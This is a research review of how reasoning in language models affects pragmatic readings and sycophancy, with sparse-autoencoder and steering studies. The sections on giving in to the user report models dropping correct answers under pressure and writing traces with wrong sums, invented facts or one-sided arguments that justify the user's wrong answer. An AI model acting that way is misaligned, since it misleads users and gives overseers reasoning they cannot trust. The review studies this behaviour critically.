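Kou and colleagues describe the common pattern as entertaining the pragmatic reading and then cancelling it. In 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces on "some", a forced answer was pragmatic at an early cut and the final answer was literal. That percentage overstates how consistent the pattern is, because a trace needed only one pragmatic answer across up to eight cuts to count. A model with a random 13% chance of a pragmatic answer at each of eight cuts would produce about the same percentage. The average curve is better evidence, since random answers wouldn't climb to 52% and then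 fall to 1%.

Linguists have a similar dispute about people. On one view, listeners have to work out "not all", so more thought should produce more pragmatic readings. On the other, "not all" comes to mind by default, and listeners cancel it if a check of the literal meaning goes against it. The models mostly fit the second view, but a preregistered prediction by Kou and colleagues partly failed. Qwen3-14B hardly changed on a pooled set of questions that also included words such as "might".

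### When the format changes the result

Thinking increased DeepSeek-V4's pragmatic readings of "some" by 8.9 points in the Pro version and 16.9 in Flash. Both versions answered only yes/no questions, and the question format changed the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Thinking raised Claude's pragmatic readings by 21.2 points with yes/no questions but lowered them by 5.1 with three options (the second sentence must be true, may be true or must be false). Much of Claude's rise on yes/no questions came from a greater tendency to say yes, which appeared even when Kou and colleagues removed the speaker's sentence.

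Thinking changed Qwen3-8B's answers in different directions depending on the question format. When the question was reworded so that "no" was the pragmatic answer, thinking made the model more pragmatic by 22.7 points, from a starting point near zero. With three answer options, it made the model more literal again, by 34.0 points for "some". But the three-option version tells the model to assume the first sentence is true and asks whether the second follows. That is practically a logic question, and someone who understood what the speaker meant might still answer "not necessarily". GPT-5 is a more convincing case of thinking making a model more literal, because it became more literal in both formats even though its tendency to say yes increased.

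Another complication concerns word scales. "Adequate" suggests "not good" in much the way that "some" suggests "not all", but neither word belongs to logic. In Phi-4-reasoning and two Qwen3.5 models, pragmatic readings of such words jumped to between 40% and 44% after the first 32 to 64 tokens of the trace. The jump appeared only in sampled answers, the ones the models actually wrote. Kou and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the two options directly:

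L = log [p(pragmatic) / p(literal)]

In Phi-4-reasoning, L rose only from −1.08 to −1.00 (a negative value means the literal option is more probable). L also stayed negative in Qwen3.5-9B. The jump was too consistent to be noise, but it had disappeared by the end of the trace. A study that recorded only the written answers would have reported a change of interpretation that the probabilities barely support.

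### Logic or an exam?

A model could switch to a literal reading late in its reasoning because of a logical step. It writes that "some" means "at least one", infers that this is compatible with "all", and answers accordingly. Or the trace could drift into the style of someone taking an exam, where questions have strict answers and the wording may be meant to mislead.

In one published trace, a model was asked whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. It wrote that "some" means at least one, which is a point of logic. It also argued from the question's wording, as an exam candidate would, writing that the question was about "a good way, not if it's the best".

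Kou and colleagues tried to steer how models read "some" by starting the trace with one of three sentences of equal length. The table shows how often the models then read the word pragmatically.

| How the trace began | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 29.5% | 65.4% | 39.7% |
| Thinking on, nothing added | 0.0% | 15.4% | 1.3% |
| Sentence about what the speaker intends | 12.8% | 29.5% | 44.9% |
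| Sentence about careful, step-by-step reasoning | 2.6% | 10.3% | 11.5% |
| Sentence about what the words strictly entail | 9.0% | 9.0% | 5.1% |

The sentence about intention restored more pragmatic readings than the other sentences did in every model. This doesn't settle whether an exam register caused the literal readings, because the sentence both gives the model something different to work out and marks the exchange as a conversation. If an exam register were the cause, we might expect the sentence about careful reasoning to make the readings more literal, which happened only in Qwen3-32B. But the other two models were already so literal that they could hardly become more so. The experiment was preliminary, and the scores varied considerably between runs.

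With thinking mode off, an ordinary step-by-step prompt also made the models more literal, though less so than thinking mode did. Qwen3-8B fell from 29.5% to 10.3% and Qwen3-32B from 65.4% to 46.2%.

What a model reasons about seems to matter, as well as how much it reasons. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight models 1,886 multiple-choice questions in English and Mandarin about irony, indirect requests and other remarks that need interpretation. They turned built-in reasoning off or down to its minimum and compared two kinds of prompt. Prompts for step-by-step reasoning slightly raised the proportion of errors that were literal readings, while prompts to reason about the speaker's mental state lowered it. This pattern held in both languages, and for both purpose-written questions and television dialogue. When models avoided the literal reading, they often chose a different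 misinterpretation instead.

Training results offer the register explanation some support. The developers of OLMo-3 published versions of the model from each stage of its training. When answering without reasoning, the earliest version read "some" pragmatically 75.6% of the time. After training on examples of written reasoning, the rate was 39.7%. Training the same early version with rewards for correct maths answers instead resulted in a rate of 78.2%. So OLMo-3 became more literal by imitating the form of written reasoning, while rewards for correct maths had no such effect. However, a Qwen model's pragmatic rate rose from 41.0% to 85.9% after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

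Cutting traces at particular sentences would be more informative than cutting them at fixed lengths. If the logic causes the answer to change, the model should abandon the pragmatic reading just after it writes that "some" is compatible with "all", even if an experimenter rewrites the passage as a chat between friends. If the exam-like style causes the change, the answer should stay literal when that sentence is removed and the style is kept.

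### Giving in to the user

Readings of "some" provide little evidence about kindness. Agreeing with a mistaken user is closer to a sociable shift, and researchers have tried to find when the answer changes in these cases too.

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each conversation, the user revealed some uncertainty or personal stake, asked a school science question and suggested a wrong answer. One user said their grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, then asked what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The right answer was earthquakes and volcanoes. Duszenko kept only questions that the model usually got right without such pressure.

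To find out which sentences mattered, Duszenko let the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it:

importance = accuracy from before the sentence − accuracy from after it

A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if accuracy falls by at least 50 percentage points. In the tsunami conversation, the model favoured the right answer until its fifth sentence, which mentioned the destroyed village. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model Duszenko examined most closely, 87% of the traces in which the model gave in contained a strong anchor. Anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through, so the model tended to commit to an answer early, but after it had started reasoning.

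The content of the anchors fits the justification explanation better than a switch to a friendly register. A judge model classified 41% of them as plausible-sounding but false reasoning, 22% as going along with the user's suggestion, and only 6% as putting support for the user ahead of correctness.

The number of anchors is puzzling, though. The importance scores of all the sentences in a trace add up to the total fall in accuracy from start to finish, which can't be more than 100 points, so a trace can have at most two anchors unless accuracy recovers in between. Duszenko reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors from 509 traces, and the model gave in in only 101 of them. Either accuracy fell and recovered repeatedly within these traces, or the labels don't follow the formula exactly.

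Duszenko also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect an anchor before it arrived. Their accuracy was 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt, depending on the model, and 73% to 78% at the anchor itself, compared with 50% for guessing. Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt doesn't determine it. The increase supports the first claim, but for three of the four models the probes were already at least 63% accurate before the model wrote anything, so the prompt had probably influenced the outcome. In one comparison, a classifier that saw only the words of the trace also did at least as well as the probe for two models. As *Why2Speak* (2026) warns, a probe late in a trace may simply pick up what the model has already written.

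### Less agreement, better excuses

Duszenko didn't include a comparison without reasoning. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with and without reasoning on about 6,000 questions, half of which had no correct answer. The researchers added either a user's opinion ("I think the answer might be...") or a suggestion from a Stanford professor, always in favour of an option the model hadn't chosen by itself. The table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer for the suggested one.

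| Model | User, direct answer | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

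Reasoning made five of the six models more resistant to flattery, some much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave in more often after reasoning, so reasoning does not always protect against flattery. The models were asked to answer directly but not forced to, and o3-mini reasons internally either way, so the comparison may understate the effect of reasoning. All six models are fairly old. On questions without a correct answer, such as moral dilemmas, models gave in more often whether or not they reasoned.

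When a model did give in, its trace could make the answer look justified and persuade a reader who might have been suspicious of a bare "yes, you're right". On factual questions, the trace most often supported a different answer, or none, and then gave the suggested one at the end. Some traces contained wrong sums or invented facts that favoured the suggestion. On questions without a correct answer, the usual fault was to list all the advantages of the suggested option and none of its drawbacks.

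The traces that resisted were not much more candid. Most of them reached the original answer without mentioning the suggestion at all.

If the tone of the trace caused the answer to change, traces written under pressure should sound different. Feng and colleagues found little change in their length, sentence structure or emotional tone. This is only weak evidence against the tone version of the register explanation, because they pooled traces in which the answer changed under pressure with traces in which it didn't.

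They also looked inside the three open models. A technique called the Tuned Lens translates the activity at each layer into a prediction of the next token, which made it possible to compare the model's original answer with the suggested one:

ΔL = logit(original answer) − logit(suggested answer)

A logit is a score that the model converts into a probability, so a negative ΔL means that the model favours the suggestion. The models already favoured it before they wrote anything, but less so when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Feng and colleagues infer that the instruction alone weakens the suggestion's influence.

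The register explanation predicts this kind of early effect, in the direction of less agreement. But the scores of both options may also be closer together simply because a model about to write "First, let's consider" isn't about to name an option. In that case, the instruction should also weaken the model's preference for its own answer when nobody has suggested another.

Feng and colleagues then divided each trace into ten parts and measured ΔL after each part. In traces that ended in agreement, the lean towards the suggestion grew as the reasoning went on, and in traces that corrected an initial lean, it faded. They conclude that agreement develops during the reasoning rather than being fixed at the start. The overall direction was almost guaranteed because they had sorted the traces by how they ended. The gradual change is more informative, but an average can change gradually even if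 each trace switches suddenly, as long as the switches come at different points.

### When the outcome is settled early

A strong enough cue seems to leave the reasoning with little to decide. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures this with the same sort of continuation that Duszenko used. V is the probability that the model, carrying on from the text so far, ends with the answer it originally gave, and Q is the same probability after one more step. The step's advantage is

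A = Q − V,

and a step counts as consequential if it changes the probability by clearly more than 10 percentage points in either direction.

The test used 100 real-life stories in which most readers had judged the author to be in the wrong, and a cue suggesting that the author wasn't. The cue raised the rate at which Qwen3-1.7B sided with the author from 37% to 95%, while the share of responses with a consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. That share still fell when the researchers left out stories where the model would have sided with the author without the cue. In one example with the cue, the probability of the final answer was close to 100% from the beginning, and no step made a difference.

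A step can be necessary and still have an advantage of zero if the model would otherwise have written an equivalent one. In the same study, thinking mode improved maths scores mainly because the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Those models may still have needed to write out the working. For the stories, the low figure means that the verdict was predictable. Forcing an answer before the first step would test whether the model had already reached that verdict.

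Probe studies disagree on how early models decide. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it produced any reasoning tokens. Altering the internal activity behind the decision flipped the behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, and the model often justified the new choice in its trace. *Why2Speak* reports nearly the opposite for a model that can act or abstain. Three quarters of the way through the trace, a probe predicted the decision hardly better than the text alone did, and it became almost perfect only at the end.

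These results may be compatible. When a cue pulls nearly every answer the same way, the trace has little room to affect the answer. In Duszenko's conversations, the model resisted the user in most sampled traces, so a single sentence could still change the outcome.

### Long traces and borrowed ones

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on questions about clocks, medical images, maths diagrams and photographs, with a user who insisted on a wrong answer. The correlation between the length of the reasoning trace and agreement with the user was weak, and its sign differed between models. If reasoning steadily weakened or strengthened a model's resistance, agreement should have varied consistently with length.

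This is weaker evidence than a dose experiment, because the amount each model wrote was not fixed and may have been larger when a question was hard. A correlation can also miss a curve that rises and then falls, like Qwen3-8B's curve for "some".

Islam and colleagues also tried a kind of trace transplant on questions where a model had given in to every form of pressure. They replaced the model's trace with the correct one it had written before the user objected, left the objection in the prompt, and had the model write only a final answer. On the maths questions, 79.2% of the answers became correct. As in Chen and colleagues' transplants, some of this improvement may have occurred because the trace explicitly stated its conclusion.

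On yes/no questions about medical images, the same treatment corrected only 31.4% of the answers. In most cases, the model still agreed with the user even with its own correct reasoning in its context, so the user's message must have affected those answers by some route other than the written reasoning.

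## What changes inside the model

To look for influences that bypass the written trace, researchers can examine the numbers a model computes before it picks each token. Several groups have searched these numbers for a sign of reasoning, and one group made a model reason step by step by changing them. The groups disagree about whether they have found reasoning itself or only the style of writing that goes with it.

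### Activations, features and steering

For every token it processes, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long, which each layer reads and updates. One number means little by itself because it usually helps represent many unrelated things. Researchers therefore treat the whole list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where one direction might correspond to French text and another to surprise.

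A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that finds such directions. It converts an activation h into a list of strengths z, with one entry per direction, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = φ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The function φ typically sets negative values to zero, and each column of W_dec is one direction. A direction and its strength together make up a feature, and a feature "fires" when its strength rises above zero. Researchers train the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

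|h − ĥ|² + λ · Σ|z_i|

The left-hand term measures how much the copy differs from the original. The other term penalizes every active feature, so the network learns to represent each token with only a few of its tens of thousands of features. Some versions instead keep the K strongest features and set the others to zero.

To name a feature, a person or another model reads the passages where it fires most strongly and guesses what they have in common. Steering tests what the feature does. While the model writes, the experimenter adds the feature's direction d to the activation with a chosen strength s:

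h′ = h + s · d

If the output changes, and adding other directions of similar size doesn't change it in the same way, the feature can affect what the model writes.

### Thought and style arrive together

Researchers usually look for reasoning features by giving a model some reasoning text and some other text, then ranking its features by how much their activation differs between the two. But chains of thought are also full of words like "Wait", "Let's" and "First", so a feature that detects only the word "Wait" could separate the two sets of text very well.

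Some definitions of reasoning depend partly on style. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) counts a step as "non-linear" reasoning, such as checking or backtracking, if it contains a keyword like "Wait" or "Alternatively". A step that redoes a sum without such a keyword doesn't count. The paper then looks for parts of the model that respond to the steps it counted.

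### What a reasoning feature would have to do

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It should fire reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text. It should not fire on ordinary text just because that text contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider". It should keep firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different tone or vocabulary without changing the logic.

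They also argue that sparse autoencoders tend to find cues instead. Suppose that the activation during reasoning has two parts:

h = a · v₁ + b · g

The term a · v₁ always points in the same direction because it comes from a recurring cue, such as the word "wait". The term b · g is spread randomly and evenly over k − 1 other directions, and it varies between passages because people can phrase and organize the same reasoning in many ways.

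The penalty λ reduces the strength in every direction by λ/2 and sets any strength below λ/2 to zero. The cue uses only one direction, so it loses λ/2 once. The varied part loses λ/2 in each direction it uses, and if it uses many, almost no strength is left in any of them.

For example, if a and b both equal 1 and λ is 0.5, the cue keeps 75% of its strength, or 56% of its energy (the square of its strength). The varied part keeps about 42% of its energy if it covers 4 directions and about 0.2% if it covers 100.

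This argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. If every act of checking a result moved the activation in the same direction, the autoencoder would keep that direction as easily as it keeps the one for "wait". Ma and colleagues present the mathematics as motivation for their experiments, and the conclusion depends on the experiments.

### A few words in ordinary text

Ma and colleagues took 64-token passages from written reasoning and from ordinary web text. They recorded each feature's highest activation in every passage and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the averages for the two kinds of text divided by the typical spread. In each configuration (a combination of model, layer, reasoning texts and ranking method), they kept the 100 features that best separated reasoning from web text.

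They then inserted a few of the words most associated with a feature into ordinary passages, typically three tokens out of 64. In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features fired significantly more strongly after at least one kind of insertion. Between 23% and 66% showed a large increase (a d of at least 0.8).

Dependence on single words varies considerably between models. Across all 22 configurations, the share with any significant increase ranged from 43% to 96%, and the share with a large increase ranged from 1% to 66%. The lowest figures came from two older Gemma 2 models.

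In one configuration, the insertions raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 produced by real reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text. A few very active features probably account for most of the match in the averages.

A reasonable objection to this test is that it would reject some features even if they were an important part of how reasoning starts. A feature that prepares a model to reason ought to respond to "Let's work this out" wherever the phrase appears, and would therefore fail.

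### Seven stickers and a server rack

Ma and colleagues examined 248 candidate features in the main configurations that didn't respond to inserted words. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro generate a guess about what each feature detected, based on the passages where it fired. The model then wrote ordinary passages that fitted the guess and paraphrased the original reasoning in a different style. An ordinary passage counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than 5% of that maximum.

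None of the 248 features met the criteria, nor did any of the 126 tested in the other configurations. One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired on "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers", from a problem about a girl who has 7 stickers and gives away 4. It also fired on "I first comprehensively organized the server racks", which contains no problem to solve. It did not fire on a plain version of the sticker problem ("Jane starts with 7 and gives away 4"), although the subtraction was the same.

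Another feature of the same model fired on "First, I need to" and similar phrases, even in a plan for reviewing a novel. The same content in the third person didn't activate it. Gemini described the feature as a style detector for the chain-of-thought format.

These features are poor evidence of reasoning but useful evidence about register. They show that a model can represent the manner of someone explaining a plan aloud, whether or not there is anything to work out. The register explanation requires such a signal, but it also requires the signal to change the answer, and these tests didn't measure whether it does.

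The tests were also so strict that a feature tracking reasoning most of the time could easily fail. Gemini proposed each interpretation, wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgment. It had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, with five attempts at each kind per round, and could stop after finding three of each.

Some of the counterexamples are debatable too. One "non-reasoning" passage is a plan for packing china by wrapping the plates separately, and planning is arguably a kind of reasoning. One paraphrase only states that healthcare benefits from machine learning, so it may have lost the reasoning along with the style. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning could be spread over many features or mixed with cues in a single feature.

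### Starting a chain of thought with one feature

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, by a group at the University of Virginia, tests whether changing a few features in a model can make it reason after a prompt has told it to give the answer "directly without explanations".

They gave models the same arithmetic problems with a direct prompt and with a step-by-step prompt, and compared the models' features just before the first token. They then steered the candidate features one at a time and kept those that improved accuracy. In the final tests, they steered only at the first token. The table gives the results on GSM8K.

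| Model | Features steered | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, direct with steering | Accuracy, step-by-step prompt | Average tokens (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 17, 83, 234 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 12, 53, 268 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5 | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% | 14, 357, 400 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 32, 141, 421 |
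| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 6, 243, 193 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 5, 101, 181 |

Randomly chosen features raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy only to 26.1% on average, so an arbitrary push does not have this effect.

With steering, the models used many more tokens per answer, and the published examples include written working, so steering did not make the models reason silently. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B's most likely first tokens on one problem included "$", "16" and "12". With steering, the most likely one was "Let". The feature seems to have made the model begin a worked solution, and the written steps could then improve the answer, as in ordinary chain-of-thought. The group didn't test whether starting the reply with "Let" would have worked as well.

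A step-by-step prompt may not work mainly through this feature either. On 200 problems, the feature's peak activation over the first 20 tokens averaged 0.10 with the step-by-step prompt and 0.01 with the direct one. The correlation between prompt and activation was 0.14, so the choice of prompt accounted for about 2% of the variation in activation. Steering at 15 times the feature's average magnitude shows that the feature can start a chain of thought, but an ordinary prompt may start one by other means.

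The group also tried the reverse, suppressing 25 features in Qwen3-4B while it followed a step-by-step prompt. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, even though its answers were slightly longer than before, so length alone was not enough to preserve accuracy. But the group reports no comparison with 25 random features, and suppressing that many at every token might damage a model whichever features were chosen.

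Steering rarely helped on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The group attributes this to a weak need for multi-step reasoning, but a length limit seems at least as likely an explanation. With the step-by-step prompt, five of the six models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and several averaged around 500 tokens, so their responses may have been cut off before they reached an answer. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which averaged over 3,500 tokens on these questions, improved from 34.3% to 42.9% with a chain of thought. The GPQA results are therefore a poor guide to questions that really need no calculation, such as what to say about a cake.

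### "First" and "Next" without the reasoning

The steered feature in Llama 3.1 8B was less active when the model had to restate a problem step by step than when it had to answer directly. The Virginia group's pseudo-reasoning prompt asked for expressions such as "First", "Next" and "Therefore" but prohibited calculations and intermediate reasoning. The group concludes that the feature is linked to reasoning computation, not surface formatting.

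The result is evidence against a mere response to formatting, but not against register in the wider sense. Restating a problem differs from solving it, and this prompt explicitly prohibited solving. A feature meaning "this is a request to work something out" would give the same result, and one version of the register explanation predicts roughly that instruction signal.

The comparison with the direct prompt is also less striking than it sounds. The feature's activation averaged 0.01 with a direct prompt in the correlation test, and if it was as low here, it could hardly have fallen further. The group tried only one pseudo-reasoning prompt, on one model.

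### Do the two results conflict?

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ma and colleagues measured what features respond to when a model reads finished text, whereas the Virginia group measured the effect of turning a feature up while the model writes.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) shows that a feature that responds strongly to something in the input may not steer the output toward it. For example, one feature fires strongly on the word "primary", but turning it up didn't make a model write about primary things. At high strength, the model just repeated "school", as if finishing the phrase. Other features respond less distinctively to input but steer the output well. A search for features that separate two sets of text will therefore tend to find features that detect well, while a search for features that raise accuracy will find ones that steer well. *Enhancing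 SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best ones for steering.

This may explain why steering did not improve accuracy in a small experiment by Ma and colleagues. When they amplified three of their top-ranked features in Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems fell from 26.7% to 20.0% with one feature and to 10.0% with another, and stayed the same with the third. On GPQA it fell with all three. However, their prompt already asked for a chain of thought, and the Virginia group also found that steering usually added little once a model was reasoning.

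Both teams studied Gemma 3 4B and 12B, but they looked at different layers and used different autoencoders, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Ma and colleagues examined layers 17, 22 and 27. The Virginia group steered at layer 29 in the 4B model and layer 31 in the 12B model.

They still disagree about interpretation. Ma and colleagues warn that turning up a feature for "wait" would make a model write "wait" more often, which could lead to more backtracking even if the feature represented only the word. The Virginia group's feature, which brought "Let" to the top of the list, could work in the same way. The evidence does not establish the group's claim that this feature reflects reasoning computation. Supporting that claim would require running the insertion and paraphrase tests on the feature.

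For now, the most cautious reading is that the feature can switch a model into writing a worked solution, and the model then calculates the answer through the steps it writes. On this reading, the register explanation and the reasoning explanation each account for part of the effect. On sums, the switch would matter only because of the text that follows it. In the cake example, the switch itself might change whether the model chooses "terrible" or "not amazing", but neither team tested a question of that kind.

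### How "Oh!" helped with arithmetic

Kim and colleagues chose a feature for its social character. It fires on words like "Oh!" when a speaker is surprised or has just realized something. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. A judge model read about 50 passages where each feature fired and estimated what share came from conversations. For the chosen feature, the estimate was 65.7%, which put it in the top 1% of features.

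They tested the feature on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Turning the feature up at every token raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%. Turning it down by the same amount lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, so the unmodified model probably didn't rely on it much.

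With the feature turned up, the traces contained more questions, changes of viewpoint and disagreements, and on average nearly six more checks of a result against the target. One of these traces included "Wait, let me see" and "Another idea", whereas traces with the feature turned down were flat and declarative.

Kim and colleagues also steered 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, each on 16 puzzles. The conversational features improved accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points more than the others (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8). This is a fairer estimate of the general effect of conversational features than the 28-point rise, which came from a feature the researchers had picked by hand. But only the conversational features had to be ones that usually fire near the start of a sentence, so words that open sentences may explain even this smaller difference.

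Still, the experiment makes it harder to treat reasoning and register as competing explanations. "Oh!" is conversational and contains no information about the numbers in a puzzle. But people who write "Oh!" or "Wait" often go on to correct themselves, so a model that writes a likely continuation will tend to correct itself too, and the correction can contain a real calculation. In that case, the conversational manner is part of how the model reasons. Rewriting the trace in a neutral tone to isolate the reasoning might therefore remove some of it.

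It is less clear how the feature raised accuracy. Kim and colleagues estimated a direct effect of 0.228 and an indirect effect of 0.066 through four strategies: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. The strategies accounted for about 22% of the total effect. The direct effect covers everything they didn't measure, which might include trying more combinations. Their main accuracy figures don't control for trace length, and extra attempts help in a puzzle like Countdown.

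Small models scored higher when they were trained on dialogues rather than monologues before being rewarded for correct answers, but the reason is similarly ambiguous. After 40 steps of reward training, Qwen 2.5 3B reached about 38% accuracy if it had started with dialogues and 28% with monologues. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. The dialogues and monologues covered the same problems, but in the published example, the speakers in the dialogue react to each other's ideas and recalculate, while the monologue goes straight to the solution and verifies it. The models may have benefited from seeing problems explored, and the conversational form may just have been a convenient way to show this.

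The steering experiment used one model and one number puzzle, and the prompt always asked the model to show its working. Like the rest of the study, it measured the accuracy of the answers, not their tone.

### Thinking mode on and off

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B maths problems at three levels of difficulty, either letting it think as usual or keeping its thinking section empty. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each mode and examined the 20 most active features in each.

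The most active feature in thinking mode fired on phrases like "Wait, let's see" and "Maybe this approach isn't working", and in the middle of calculations. The most active feature in non-thinking mode fired mainly on LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas. On easy problems, reasoning words such as "therefore" and "first" made up 6.1% of the tokens that activated the top features in thinking mode and 2.9% in non-thinking mode. On medium problems, the gap almost disappeared (5.5% and 5.3%).

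The difference in register resembles that between what someone mutters while working on scrap paper and the neat solution they hand in. Cheng and colleagues interpret it as a difference in mechanism, between verbal deduction and symbol manipulation. But a feature that fires on "Wait, let's see" is the kind that Ma and colleagues warn about. The two autoencoders also learned their features from different text with different training settings, so a difference between the two sets of features may come from the autoencoders rather than the model.

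Cheng and colleagues then suppressed three of the most active features, one at a time, while the model was thinking. The traces lost much of their LaTeX, and the model put its final answer in the required box in at most 10% of cases. The output also became more repetitive and up to 454% longer. Suppressing one feature added about 34 phrases such as "wait" and "let me" per 1,000 tokens, while suppressing another removed about 19.

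They conclude that reasoning and formatting share the same internal machinery. That would fit the idea that style and thought are hard to separate, but a simpler explanation is that the suppression may have broken the model. A model stuck repeating itself never reaches the boxed answer, whatever the feature normally does. Suppressing random features of similar strength would help distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't report such a test or how many of the answers were correct.

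Turning thinking off doesn't always stop a model from reasoning either, as the *Thinking Inertia* tests showed. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found 113 reflective tokens in Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of maths problems with thinking off, and a judge classified the answers as implicit reasoning. An older Qwen model without a thinking mode produced no reflective tokens, and the judge classified its answers as containing no reasoning. But the older model's answers averaged 703 tokens, which is very long for maths answers without reasoning, so the judge may have mistaken the reflective style for reasoning.

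### Signs of giving in

The closest internal evidence of a shift toward a social register comes from models that agree with a mistaken user. Feng and colleagues tracked the preference for the user's answer through the layers of three models, but this shows which answer the model favors at each layer, not why.

Probes were more accurate at picking out sentences that led to agreement than sentences that led to a correct answer, by 3.1 to 6.3 percentage points in three models and 13.5 in the fourth. Duszenko suggests that this is because a model has to suppress what it knows in order to agree, and the conflict changes its activations. If so, the change should be clearer when the model was more confident of the right answer, and it should appear mainly in the layers that select the answer.

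Sentences that lead to agreement may also be easier to recognize, for instance because they mention the user's grandmother. Duszenko counters that the probes did better than text-only classifiers on sentences that had a large effect on the answer. Paraphrases like those of Ma and colleagues would be a stronger check. The suppression account would be much more convincing if a sentence still led the model to give in, and the probe still detected it, after its personal details and sympathetic tone were removed.

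## Whether accuracy instructions remove the shift

A step-by-step prompt might make a model's answers more sociable by signalling the wrong kind of conversation. If so, an instruction to be accurate might correct the signal and undo the change. Such instructions often change a model's answers, although a request for sincerity made one model's answers more conventional. It is still unknown whether they undo a change caused by reasoning, and in the closest experiment, the reasoning models already leaned towards being informative.

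### How frank a speaker wants to seem

That experiment, by Murthy and colleagues, uses the model of polite speech that explained the choice of "not amazing" for a one-star cake. The speaker weighs informing the baker, making the baker feel good, and appearing to balance honesty and kindness in a particular way. A separate number, φ, sets the balance the speaker wants to project, from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative).

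To give φ a precise meaning, the model imagines a simpler speaker who has only the first two aims and scores each phrase as

φ · log P(s|u) + (1 − φ) · E(V|u).

A listener hears the phrase u and takes it literally. P(s|u) is the probability that this listener assigns to the true rating s, and E(V|u) is the average rating the listener infers. The table gives an example for a one-star cake, using invented numbers.

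| Phrase | Probability the listener gives to one star | Average rating inferred | Score at φ = 0.9 | Score at φ = 0.5 | Score at φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 0.80 | 1.2 | −0.08 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| "Not amazing" | 0.25 | 2.5 | −1.00 | 0.56 | 1.72 |
| "Amazing" | 0.01 | 4.9 | −3.65 | 0.15 | 3.00 |

As φ falls, the best phrase changes from "terrible" to "not amazing" to "amazing". A listener who understands this can guess from "not amazing" that the speaker cares about both honesty and kindness. The presentational term, U_pre, is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the φ the speaker had in mind.

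φ describes the image the speaker wants to project, and the weights ω describe how much each aim counts. A rise in φ is therefore not quite the same as a rise in honesty, because wanting to seem frank is also a social aim.

### Reasoning and the instruction to be informative

Murthy and colleagues gave models 13 situations in which someone asks for an opinion of their cake, poem or presentation. The models chose from eight phrases, and the researchers estimated the values of φ, the weights ω and the speaker's consistency α that best explained the choices. With no goal in the prompt, φ was higher in reasoning models than in their non-reasoning counterparts, by 0.228 at low effort and 0.211 at medium effort. Since φ ranges from 0 to 1, these are substantial shifts towards information.

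The weights changed less consistently. The reasoning models from Anthropic and OpenAI had a higher weight on information, but only Anthropic's had a clearly lower weight on the listener's feelings. Google's did not differ significantly in any of the three weights.

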